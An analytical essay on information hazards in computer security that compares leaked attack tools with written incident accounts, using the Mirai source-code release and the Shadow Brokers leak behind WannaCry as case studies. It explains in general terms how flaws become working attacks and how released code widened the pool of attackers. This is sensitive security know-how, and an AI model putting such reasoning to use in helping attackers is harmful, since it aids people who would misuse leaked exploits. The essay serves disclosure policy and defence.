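# Leaked attack tools and written incident accounts as information hazards, from Mirai and WannaCry to AI

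## What a working tool gives an attacker that a description does not

Information hazards in computer security are risks that come from publishing true facts about attacks and the flaws behind them. When an attack becomes known, two kinds of material can reach the public. An artifact is something an attacker can run or use directly, such as source code, a program that breaks into a system, a kit for building such programs, the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make it up), or a working prompt. An account is a written description of an incident or a flaw that contains nothing that runs. Researchers, companies and governments have long argued over how much of either to release, and much of that argument is about how much work an attacker still has to do after reading or downloading the material.

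Mirai was a program that took over cameras, video recorders and similar devices with weak or default passwords and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, which then flooded websites with traffic. On 30 September 2016 a hacker under the name Anna-senpai posted its source code. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Releases Source Code of IoT Malware Mirai*, the files held the code for the infected device, for the servers that command it and for supporting tools, along with instructions for setting up a botnet. Anyone who had the files could compile and run them. Three days later Fortune (2016) reported the release, naming the forum, the target of the best-known attack and its peak traffic of 620 gigabits per second. A reader of that article who wanted a botnet would still have had to write the program. So would a reader of the much longer account,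 56 pages, that the antivirus company Dr. Web had already published.

### Four types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued these hazards without weighing the harms against the benefits of openness. Part of the catalogue sorts them by the form in which the information travels, and four of those forms are relevant to computer attacks.

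A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Source code for an attack is also a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction for a bomb may be enough for a developer who can work out the rest, and so may proof that someone has done it. An attention hazard comes from drawing an adversary's attention to a particular way of doing harm. It can arise even when everything is already public, because the adversary has countless options and has to search among them. Bostrom's example is a public debate so focused on defence against viral weapons that an enemy concludes viruses are worth looking into. The Fortune article on Mirai created a small attention hazard by naming the forum where the code was. A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy, as a firm might imitate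 the way a competitor organises its work. An incident report that describes how a criminal group divided up its tasks could serve other groups in the same way.

The distinction between artifacts and accounts does not match Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards. His examples of hazardous data include a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, which cannot be run like a program. A technical write-up that identifies the faulty line in a program and the input that breaks it would ordinarily be called an account, but it is also hazardous data. Accounts therefore differ a great deal, and one that contains no code can still be a data hazard.

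Withholding information can also backfire. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often do, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which he called rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An incident report with an obvious omission could similarly draw a curious attacker's attention to what was left out.

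### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch, and a one-day is one that is public and patched but still open on many machines. Turning a flaw into a successful attack takes several separate jobs, and the best account of them is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation. It draws on records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a single group of professional researchers handled between 2002 and 2016, and on interviews with others in the trade.

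Building a working tool starts with finding a flaw. Researchers read code, or use automated tools to feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and then trace the crash to its cause. Many crashes reveal no usable flaw. Ablon and Bogart asked what share of bugs turned out to be useful and got answers ranging from under 1 percent to as high as 50 percent, so the effort this stage takes is hard to estimate.

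The next step is writing the exploit. A researcher who can trigger the flaw at will has a proof of concept, an exploit that shows the flaw is real but may work on only one version of the software. In the RAND records, 14 percent of the entries never got past this stage. In about half of the cases without a finished exploit, the attack needed a capability or condition that was missing. In the others, the team already had enough exploits for the same code.

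Making an exploit reliable takes separate work. It has to work on different versions and configurations of its target, and some teams list every combination and test each one about 1,000 times. Many exploits also chain several vulnerabilities together, so one unreliable step makes the whole exploit unreliable. One team took a median of 22 days to get from discovering a vulnerability to a fully working exploit. It finished 71 percent of its exploits within a month, but 10 percent took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955.

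An exploit only gets the attacker into a system. The payload, which then does something there such as copying files or keeping access for later, must be built separately. It has to be more dependable than the exploit, because a payload that crashes the machine can give the operation away. Ablon and Bogart heard one estimate that put the price of such an implant at $1 million. The attacker must also choose targets and run the attack against them. An exploit that worked in a quiet laboratory can fail on a busy network, so a skilled operator may know to wait until the office has closed.

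An artifact can complete most of the steps on this list. With a finished exploit, the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw, write the exploit or, usually, make it reliable. A packaged tool adds the payload, and a program that spreads by itself also picks its targets. Mirai's code, for example, included a scanner that looked for more devices to infect. The attacker is left mostly with operating the tool, and Anna-senpai's instructions covered part of that. The only step an account can complete is finding the flaw, though a precise account also shortens the writing, since the reader knows what the exploit has to do.

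The 22 days are therefore a rough measure of the work that remains after a good description. The specialists in the RAND records had usually found the flaw themselves, so they began with a better understanding than someone reading a description would have. The records are also old, and the figure may now be too high because language models can write exploits.

Ablon and Bogart relayed a comparison between exploit development and cooking, in which anyone can follow a recipe to reproduce a dish, but it takes a chef to turn new ingredients into a new one. They meant it as a reason to doubt that books and conference talks had made everyone an exploit developer. But it also implies that a sufficiently complete written description would let someone without a developer's skill reproduce an existing exploit.

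### A scale of published material

Because accounts vary so much, it helps to place what can be published on a scale from a bare notice to a finished tool.

| Published material | What an attacker can skip | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement that an incident happened | Doubt about whether such an attack is possible | Everything |
| Cause in general terms, such as "a flaw in a file-sharing service" | Part of the search | Find the particular flaw, then all later steps |
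| Named component and flaw | Most of the search | Write the exploit, make it reliable, add a payload, choose targets, operate |
| Patch | The rest of the search, for a reader who can compare old code with new | The same steps, against machines whose owners have not installed the patch |
| Proof of concept | The search and a first version of the exploit | Make it reliable, add a payload, choose targets, operate |
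| Packaged tool | Everything through the payload, and sometimes the choice of targets | Operate, and often choose targets |

A patch is software meant to protect people, but anyone who compares the program before and after can see what the vendor changed. Unlike the other items in the table, a patch also reduces the number of machines open to attack. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to catalogued vulnerabilities. Of these exploits, 14 percent came out before the patch, 23 percent within a week after it and 50 percent within a month after it, with an average delay of 37 days. This timing is consistent with patches leading people to flaws but does not prove that they do, because many researchers finish an exploit early and hold it back until the vendor has a fix.

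Security teams already grade the upper part of this scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky (2007), in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, described as an open framework for rating flaws from 0 to 10. One CVSS measure covers the state of exploit code. *Exploit Maturity*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the measure's successive definitions. The older versions ran from "unproven" through "proof of concept", which a skilled attacker may have to modify substantially, and "functional", which works in most situations, to "high". The current version has three grades: no known exploit code or attacks, a public proof of concept, and "attacked", which applies when someone has reported attacks or when toolkits that simplify them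 exist, in public or in private.

Under the old definition, a flaw received the top grade, "high", if reliable automated code existed for it, or if it needed no exploit code and the details were widely available. A device that still has its factory password is a simple example of the second case, since anyone who knows the password can log in. For flaws like that, there is almost no difference between the third row of the table and the last, at least for an attack on one device. Mirai's targets were of this type, and its code added scale, since no one could log in to a hundred thousand cameras by hand.

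### Remaining work

The remaining work is what an attacker must still do to turn the published material into a working attack. It depends on the reader as much as on the document. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that a publication helps attackers only to the extent that they can absorb and apply it, and only if they would not have had the knowledge anyway. The people who gain most are therefore those who can use the material but could not have discovered it themselves, a range the paper called the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends that zone to people with much less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe called this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run attack programs they could not have written.

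Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 groups can build a working attack from a published description, and that 1,000 groups, including those 10, can run a finished tool. Releasing the tool as well as the description then equips another 990 groups. If 3 of the 10 would have found the flaw on their own, the description adds 7 attackers and the tool adds 997, compared with publishing nothing.

Now suppose better tutorials or language models make the work easier, so that 300 groups can build the tool from the description. The finished tool still equips 1,000, so the risk from releasing it hasn't changed. By this measure, the description has become thirty times as dangerous, and holding back the code now keeps out 700 groups instead of 990. If 900 groups could build it from the description, the choice between publishing text and publishing code would hardly matter.

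The count ignores differences in skill and changes over time, which could reverse a decision. Ten competent groups may do more damage than several hundred amateurs, and the competent groups are the ones that can build a tool from a description. Any of the 10 can also publish what they build, and then all 1,000 have it. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise argued that publishing a research paper, even without code, often leads to further work that lowers the barrier for others. Holding back a tool may therefore provide a delay more often than lasting safety, and how useful the delay is depends on what defenders do with it.

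The same reasoning applies within a single publication. An AI paper may contain an insight, code and model weights, and Shevlane and Dafoe expected each to help different people. The insight matters most to strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter to those who cannot afford to train the model.

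### What defenders gain

Defenders learn from an account that a problem exists, which of their systems to check and what to fix. They may also get indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file hash or a network address that help them recognise the same attack on their own machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the value of this information depends on whether defenders already knew it, how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software meets these conditions well, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and many programs install patches automatically.

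A written account can favour attackers even if its author releases no tool, when the flaw it describes is slow to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a paper showing how to derive the master key to a building's locks from one ordinary key. The paper contained no software, but there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, building by building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

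Artifacts are useful to defenders too. Ablon and Bogart pointed to penetration testing, in which a company has friendly attackers try to break into its own systems, and to firms that sell subscribers advance information on zero-days for testing and protection. Defenders can also use recovered code to identify an attack. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* describes how Censys researchers identified code from an unprotected server as Moobot, a descendant of Mirai. The source contained, unchanged, two distinctive values that earlier analysts had published as marks of Moobot, so the researchers needed both the code and the older written accounts to identify it.

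Few of these uses require a public release. A vendor can check a patch against a proof of concept received privately, and testers can work under contract. Small organisations without such contacts are the harder case. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that low-capability defenders, like low-capability attackers, find a publication harder to apply when it lacks practical tools. A hospital with two technicians may be unable to turn a description of a flaw into a test of its own servers, but it could run a finished test the same afternoon.

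## The release of the Mirai source code

Mirai spread by guessing passwords. An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, and when a device answered, it tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of processor and installed a matching copy of the bot. The new bot shut down rival malware, began looking for more devices and waited for the control server to send it a target to flood. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) drew this outline from the released source code.

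"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" (Antonakakis et al., 2017) dates the first scan to 1 August 2016. The botnet appeared about three hours later, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute, and infected 64,500 devices within 20 hours. Restarting a device removed the infection. But KrebsOnSecurity (2016), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs and the target of Mirai's best-known early attack, reported that scanning was so heavy that a restarted device could be reinfected within minutes unless the owner changed the password.

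### Why the author published it

Anna-senpai was Paras Jha, who had created Mirai with Josiah White and Dalton Norman. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Jha and White ran a company that sold protection to Minecraft server operators, launched the attacks it offered to stop, and rented out attack time to others.

In the forum post that announced the release, Jha wrote that he had made his money and that too many people were looking at such devices. He also complained that internet providers were cleaning up, which had cut his usual maximum from 380,000 bots to about 300,000. Krebs doubted that Jha was being generous. He wrote that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they are not the only people who have it. Jha's plea agreement later confirmed this guess. According to the passage quoted in eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for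 Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, he posted the code "to create plausible deniability" in case the police found it on his or his partners' computers.

That plan needed other people to download the code, which may be why Jha included instructions. Jha did not retire after the release. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* dates the end of the three men's involvement with the original Mirai to the release, but Jha and Norman admitted to infecting more than 100,000 devices between December 2016 and February 2017, mainly for advertising fraud.

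### What analysts had already described

Written accounts of Mirai had been public for a month by then. MalwareMustDie's *Linux/Mirai, how old ELF malcode is recycled* (2016) drew on samples that system administrators had begun sending to the group on 4 August, and stated that its purpose was to raise awareness. On 5 September, Paganini's *Linux/Mirai ELF, when malware is recycled could be still dangerous* (2016) noted that few antivirus products recognised the program. A week later, Boing Boing's *IoT malware exploits DVRs, home cameras via default passwords* (2016) repeated MalwareMustDie's advice that manufacturers make users change the factory password before using a device and stop leaving remote login open by default.

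Doctor Web (2016) published the fullest analysis on 27 September, three days before the release. The analysis traced Mirai through three versions going back to May, and listed the processors it ran on and the kinds of flood it could produce. Other researchers had reported that Mirai ran a certain script on devices it found, a claim that anyone with the source code could have checked. Doctor Web disagreed, saying its analysts had seen no such script, and asked for examples.

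Botnets had used default passwords to break into devices before Mirai. BASHLITE, also called Gafgyt, broke in with six common usernames and 14 common passwords, and Carna used default logins to take control of 420,000 devices. But people who read about these botnets still had to write the software themselves. A captured copy of a bot would not have spared them that work, because it received commands from servers that its author controlled.

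Rival Mirai botnets should have appeared in September if the written accounts had been enough to build them from. Black Lotus Labs, as the research team of the telecommunications company Level 3 is now called, was watching for them and reported the results in *How the Grinch Stole IoT* (2016). Until the end of September, all the Mirai control servers listed in the paper belonged to one group of domains. On 2 October, two days after the release, bots began connecting to new servers, and by 5 October the team had identified four new sets of control servers.

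Two of the four may not have belonged to new attackers. One shared an internet address with the original botnet's report server, and Level 3 could not tell whether Jha had moved or someone else had rented the same machine. Another used an address that had controlled a BASHLITE botnet in August, so its operator may have switched to better software. Even so, several copies appeared within a week of the code's release, after a month of written analysis during which none had been seen.

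### How many devices

Estimates of Mirai's size vary because the people who made them counted different things. Level 3 started from known control servers, recorded which devices communicated with them, and used those devices' other connections to find more control servers. It had identified about 213,000 bots before the release. By 19 October the new botnets had added 280,000, for a total of 493,000.

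The total was cumulative, so a device that had joined in September and dropped out after a restart still counted in October. Many news reports nevertheless treated the increase as a doubling of Mirai in about two weeks. Level 3 warned that the true number might be higher because it saw only part of the infrastructure.

Antonakakis and colleagues used a better design for measuring change over time. They relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses that ordinary traffic should not reach. Mirai's random scanning hit these addresses constantly, and they counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour from July 2016 to February 2017. They combined these counts with decoy devices that collected copies of the malware, scans that identified the makes of infected devices, records of domain-name lookups, a fake bot that listened for attack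 orders, and logs from companies that had dealt with the attacks.

MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) used about 500 servers that posed as vulnerable devices and logged whatever tried to infect them. This gave a figure of roughly 120,000 devices a day, according to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet comprised of over 120,000 IoT devices per day*.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jha's forum post | Bots under his own control, by his own claim | 380,000, falling to about 300,000 before the release |
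| MalwareTech | Devices per day that contacted decoys | About 120,000 |
| Black Lotus Labs | All devices seen so far communicating with control servers | 213,000 before the release, 493,000 by 19 October |
| Antonakakis and colleagues | Devices scanning at the start of each hour | 200,000 to 300,000 in September, a brief 600,000 in late November, about 100,000 in late February |

Counting every address seen over time can greatly overstate a botnet's size, because home devices often change their internet address. Over the seven months, the telescope received Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, but the number of devices active at one time never went much above 600,000.

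### More operators, the same devices

The hourly counts do not show the release causing a surge in infections. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the mix of networks and device types among infected devices stayed largely stable, except during rapid growth in mid-September, before the release, and in late November, when a variant began using a new exploit.

The number of people running Mirai did increase. The researchers grouped control servers by shared domains and addresses and found 33 groups with no infrastructure in common. The original botnet dominated until early October, when two newer groups overtook it. Operators also attacked each other. When the researchers instead grouped the servers by the attack orders they sent, 26 of the 93 groups had themselves been targets of Mirai attacks.

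The new operators clearly worked from the released files. Antonakakis and colleagues recovered 48 different password lists from samples of the malware and traced those that differed back to the list in the release. Mirai had existed in several versions before the release, and 24 distinct copies reached the malware database VirusTotal between 7 August and 30 September. But they treated those copies as stages of one botnet, whose makers were adding passwords and better ways to hide. The later paper *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* also attributes the spread of such botnets in significant part to the public code.

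The supply of weak devices limited what all these operators could achieve. They were searching for the same cameras and routers, and Mirai shut down competing malware on the devices it infected. Level 3 told Krebs at the time of the release that BASHLITE had taken over nearly a million such devices. Level 3 later found that 24 percent of the Mirai bots it had identified with confidence had also taken part in BASHLITE attacks. Without the Mirai code, many of the same devices would probably have ended up in some other botnet.

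The later fall in infections also had little to do with the code, which anyone could still download. Between 21 September and the end of February, one Colombian provider's network lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5 percent of its total, and a Vietnamese provider's network lost 90 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues took these drops as a sign that some providers had acted against Mirai.

### Dyn and Deutsche Telekom

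On 21 October, three weeks after the release, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and PayPal became hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack orders against Dyn's systems that day, and 71 percent of a sample of 107,000 attacking addresses matched devices they had seen running Mirai scans. Some of the orders also targeted PlayStation, and the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and other game servers between the attacks on Dyn. They concluded that the attacker was probably targeting gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident.

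Jha, White and Norman probably did not carry out the attack. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’* reported that prosecutors did not believe they had, because Jha had already posted the code.

The botnet behind it shows that other people could use the released code with little extra work. Its control domains received slightly more lookups at one large American internet provider than the original botnet's, which suggests the two were about the same size. The copies of its malware that the researchers collected showed no sign of further development. Another group kept adding passwords, but its botnet ranked only 19th of the 33 by lookups.

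The Deutsche Telekom attack required an exploit that someone had added to the released code. On 26 November the researchers saw Mirai bots scanning for the flaw it targeted, which was in a system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. The attack took more than 900,000 of the German company's customers offline, according to Censys. Police arrested a suspect in February 2017.

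This exploit produced the 600,000 peak, although the released code had given whoever wrote the exploit a complete botnet to add it to. The exploit reached a new population of routers, many of them in Europe. Networks with few earlier Mirai infections briefly joined the ten most infected, but had dropped out by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom could send a fix to its routers automatically, which few makers of cheap cameras could do.

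### What researchers did with the code

The release also helped researchers study Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues used the code to design their measurements. Mirai numbered its probes in an unusual way, which let them separate the probes from other traffic. Their network telescope recorded 116.2 billion matching packets over seven months, whereas chance would have produced about 86. They also wrote a detection rule from pieces of text in the source, and it identified as Mirai 141 of the 151 programs that attackers had tried to install on the researchers' decoys.

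Other defensive work did not depend on the source code. Engineers at the network company Akamai worked out from captured samples how bots communicated with their control server, and three days before the release they began using a fake bot to listen for attack orders. Level 3 had deduced the roles of the different servers from traffic alone, and the code later confirmed this. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) sorted variants by the settings, attack methods and password lists extracted from samples. The code saved researchers time and let them check their conclusions, but a private copy would have done the same.

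Another possible benefit, Krebs wrote, was that customers would complain if hacked devices slowed down enough home connections, and the number of vulnerable devices might then fall.

### Mirai's descendants in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after the release, many devices are still vulnerable and attackers still use the code. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* reports that Liu and Wang had sorted more than 21,000 Mirai samples into 116 branches by 2023. Many variants took little effort to make. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* traced seven variants to one person and described that person's changes to the original code as unremarkable.

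The largest recent botnets are much more powerful than the original Mirai botnet. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four of them, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes as Mirai variants. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the peak of the attack on Krebs.

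The operation had a limited effect. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active, but Censys found that within four months the number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. That count comes from a public database of volunteer submissions, so the increase may partly reflect more reporting. Nokia, which took part in the operation, reported that KimWolf split into more than 20 competing botnets while the number of devices available for attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

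Afterwards, Cloudflare (2026), which filters attack traffic for a large share of websites, saw the number of attacks above one terabit per second fall from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. But in August alone it blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it stopped that quarter.

Censys attributes this persistence more to neglected devices than to the malware. In July 2026 it found over 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005 but that is often included in software from chip makers. Owners generally cannot replace it themselves. Censys also points to BotenaGo, a malware family that follows Mirai's methods without using its code. Mirai's example may have been enough for attackers who can write their own software.

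Most of the code's users seem to keep its core functions and change how it infects devices. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) compares four variants and finds that they differ mainly in the flaws they exploit and the devices they infect. KimWolf is less directly related to Mirai. It infects Android devices such as smart televisions, often via networks that route other people's traffic through home connections, but Pulsedive reports that it took its flooding functions from Aisuru, which Censys classes as Mirai-derived.

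This reuse makes later disclosures more dangerous. In January 2026 Akamai detected a Mirai-based campaign that exploited a router flaw, public since July 2025, and a flaw in a program for automating office tasks, public only since December 2025. Someone who reads about a new flaw of this kind needs to write only the code that exploits it, because the rest of the botnet's code has been free to download since 2016.

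## The Shadow Brokers dump and WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. The tools behind it reached the public in stages, rather than all at once like Mirai's source code, so we can see what attackers did at each stage.

The tools came from the Equation Group, a team of hackers that security companies believe worked for the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Hacker News (2021), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced on 13 August 2016 that it had stolen some of the team's malware and exploits. It published samples and tried to auction the rest. On 8 January 2017 it offered more files for sale, including an exploit for the Windows file-sharing service, according to emptywheel's *In media res*. In a message quoted in emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish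 DOD with Dynamite”*, the group wrote that it had also shown screenshots of its Windows tools that month. The screenshots could confirm that the tools existed but did not let anyone run them.

On 14 March, Microsoft released a patch, MS17-010, for several flaws in the file-sharing service. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the tools that exploited them.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the previous event |
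|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The Shadow Brokers offer the Windows tools for sale | |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 65 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 |
| 9 May | A security company publishes its own source code for one of the exploits | 25 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 3 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a second global attack, uses some of the same tools | 46 |

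Attackers therefore had the patch for 31 days before they had the tools, and WannaCry came 28 days after the tools. Some press accounts misdate the leak. Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* puts it on 7 April, which would make the gaps 24 and 35 days. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a notice from the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, confirms 14 April for the Windows tools. The mistake may come from an earlier release, described by Tripwire. About a week before the Windows tools came out, the group gave out the password to a file of exploits for mostly old Linux and Unix software.

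### What the dump contained

According to *EternalBlue* (Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues, 2018), the April release held 30 exploits, 12 of them for Windows, and seven other tools. The best known exploit, EternalBlue, used flaws in the Windows file-sharing service to run an attacker's code on another computer. Most ransomware needs a person to open a malicious email or file, but EternalBlue needed only a specially crafted network message to a vulnerable machine, as Microsoft explained after WannaCry.

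DoublePulsar was a backdoor that an attacker could install with EternalBlue and then use to load any other program. The dump also included a scouting tool that checked which of the flaws a computer had. Fuzzbunch was a framework for running these tools together. The user picked an exploit, entered the target's address and a few other details, and launched the attack.

The package also spared its users at least some of the work of making the exploits reliable, which had been hard even for the NSA. Former agency employees told the Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald republished as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, that EternalBlue crashed so many targets in its early days that it was nicknamed EternalBlueScreen. Operators then needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The agency took a few years to make the exploit more stable.

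The same story distinguished the flaw, which would take "time and talent" to turn into a tool, from the exploits, which even a novice could use. This is fair for an attack on one computer at a time. But the NSA had not designed EternalBlue to spread by itself, so the makers of WannaCry still had to do some programming to combine it with code that carried the infection from machine to machine.

### Four weeks of use before WannaCry

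IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers latest NSA malware leaks* reports that researchers at the security company Recorded Future found a well-known member of a criminal forum offering detailed tutorials on the tools three days after the dump. Check Point's products first detected a large wave of attacks on 21 April, a week after the release, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

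Some of these attackers wanted to stay unnoticed. Cybereason found that Adylkuzz, a program that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, used the flaw before WannaCry did. The security company Secdo told AIwire (2017) that several groups had been using EternalBlue for weeks. The intruders it described installed backdoors and stole passwords while hiding inside legitimate Windows programs, a technique Secdo had associated mostly with state hackers.

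Machines infected with DoublePulsar replied in a recognisable way to a certain network message, so researchers could scan the internet for them. The security company Below0Day scanned twice for *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017). SC Magazine reported daily counts by BinaryEdge, a firm that collects data on internet-connected machines. The Register (2017) and iTnews' *Leaked NSA backdoor spreads throughout the world* reported running totals from the researcher Dan Tentler.

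| Who counted | When | Infected machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below0Day | 18 April | 30,626 | 5.5 million machines with the file-sharing port open to the internet |
| Tentler | 20 April | 15,196 | Preliminary search |
| Below0Day | 21 April | 56,586 | 5.2 million machines with the port open |
| BinaryEdge | 21 April | 106,410 | Worldwide scan of machines with the port open |
| BinaryEdge | 24 April | 183,107 | The same |
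| Tentler | Late April | 42,000 found, about 140,000 estimated | Partial scan of about 1.5 million machines |
| Check Point Research | Before 12 May | More than 400,000 | No method given |

The estimates differ partly because the number of infections was growing. BinaryEdge's count rose by about 25,600 a day, and at that pace it would have passed 400,000 in the first days of May, so Check Point's figure is plausible. Tentler's estimate of 140,000 is less certain than a count because he found that 2.85 percent of the machines he had scanned were infected and assumed the same rate for the rest.

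BinaryEdge found almost twice as many infections as Below0Day on 21 April, so the dates of the scans don't explain the difference. Both looked at machines with the same port open, but they may have used different detection methods or missed different machines that were slow to answer. Wccftech's *Hackers Are Using Leaked NSA Backdoors to Hack Tens of Thousands* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who doubted the accuracy of such reports. SC Magazine added to the confusion by calling the 5.2 million machines in Below0Day's second scan vulnerable. Below0Day had established only that their port was open, and many of them may have had the patch.

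A scan from outside also misses computers behind a company's firewall. It doesn't show how many attackers there were either, and Check Point could not tell whether one group or many had installed the backdoor. Still, the counts show that within a week of the dump someone had used the tools on tens of thousands of machines.

### The same ransomware with and without the exploit

WannaCry itself provides the best evidence of what EternalBlue added, because the attackers had already used the ransomware for three months without it. The security company Symantec traced the first known attack to 10 February 2017, at a single organisation. Starting on 27 March, the attackers infected at least five more. In these attacks, they stole passwords from a computer they had broken into and used them to copy the ransomware to others on the same network.

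The version of 12 May was largely the same program with EternalBlue added. It no longer needed stolen passwords, and it could reach vulnerable computers elsewhere on the internet. WannaCry went from about six known victim organisations in three months to more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, by Kulkarni and colleagues' figures. The earlier version had infected more than 100 computers in two minutes in February, but each new organisation had required a separate break-in.

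This before-and-after comparison is unusually clear for computer security. Symantec may have missed some early victims, and the attackers may have been testing the ransomware on a small scale before a larger launch they had planned anyway. Even so, they probably could not have reached so many networks by stealing passwords one organisation at a time.

Symantec attributed both versions of WannaCry to Lazarus, a group it held responsible for the destructive attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The most conspicuous user of the leaked exploit therefore appears to have been a group that could already write its own malware, though the warning about novices was reasonable.

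An FBI agent's affidavit, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, suggests this group may also have relied on defenders' work. On 18 and 21 April a researcher at the security company RiskSense posted analyses of EternalBlue on his blog. On 9 May the company published source code that its staff had written by reverse-engineering the exploit, so that testers could check their clients' systems. Someone using a North Korean internet address visited the blog on 23 and 26 April and on each of the three days up to WannaCry's release. According to the affidavit, WannaCry's makers packaged this source code into the May version.

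If that is right, the attackers used a second artifact, code that RiskSense had released for legitimate testing, within three days of its release. RiskSense could not have written that code without the leak, so the Shadow Brokers' release is still the origin of the attack. But source code is easier to build into a new program than a finished tool is, and the leaked tool came without a way to spread. The blog emptywheel doubts the affidavit's case against North Korea, partly because its chronology leaves out the January sale offer. That objection is about who was responsible and doesn't affect Symantec's comparison of the two versions.

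### Damage

Early estimates of WannaCry's reach range from 200,000 machines (Cybereason) to more than 300,000 (*Researchers Think the WannaCry Ransomware Attack Is Similar to Those*, a 2017 Reuters report carried by Fortune). The attack disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. It also affected uninfected organisations that took their computers offline to update them. The total could have been higher, but the researcher known as MalwareTech, who had also mapped Mirai, found and triggered a switch in the program that stopped it from spreading.

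Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says WannaCry and NotPetya each caused "billions of dollars in damages" but gives no breakdown. BlackBerry's *Threat Spotlight* (2017) found that NotPetya used EternalRomance, another exploit from the dump. It is uncertain how much of NotPetya's damage came from the leaked tools.

WannaCry's operators earned very little by comparison. According to the affidavit, about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000 by early August 2017. That is roughly one payment for every 700 infected computers. Even if the damage was only $2 billion, it was some 14,000 times what the attackers collected. An estimate of a leaked tool's potential harm based on what criminals can earn with it would be far too low.

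Other attackers kept using the tools. Six days after WannaCry, Check Point saw a program called EternalRocks that combined several of the leaked exploits. Kulkarni and colleagues list the BadRabbit ransomware and two more cryptocurrency-mining campaigns among the later uses of the tools.

### Could attackers have built it from the patch?

From 14 March, anyone with the right skills could have used the patch to find the flaw. They had 31 days to build an exploit before the dump, and the professionals in Ablon and Bogart's study needed a median of 22.

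There is little sign that anyone built an exploit from the patch before the dump. The first large wave of attacks Check Point saw came afterward. WannaCry's makers had a motive, since they were attacking organisations throughout this period, but they kept stealing passwords instead. Someone at the same North Korean address visited a Microsoft website on many days from 23 March onward, but the site covered many products, and the FBI did not know whether the visitor ever opened the page about this flaw. If these were the same people and they were studying the patch, they had not used an exploit before the dump.

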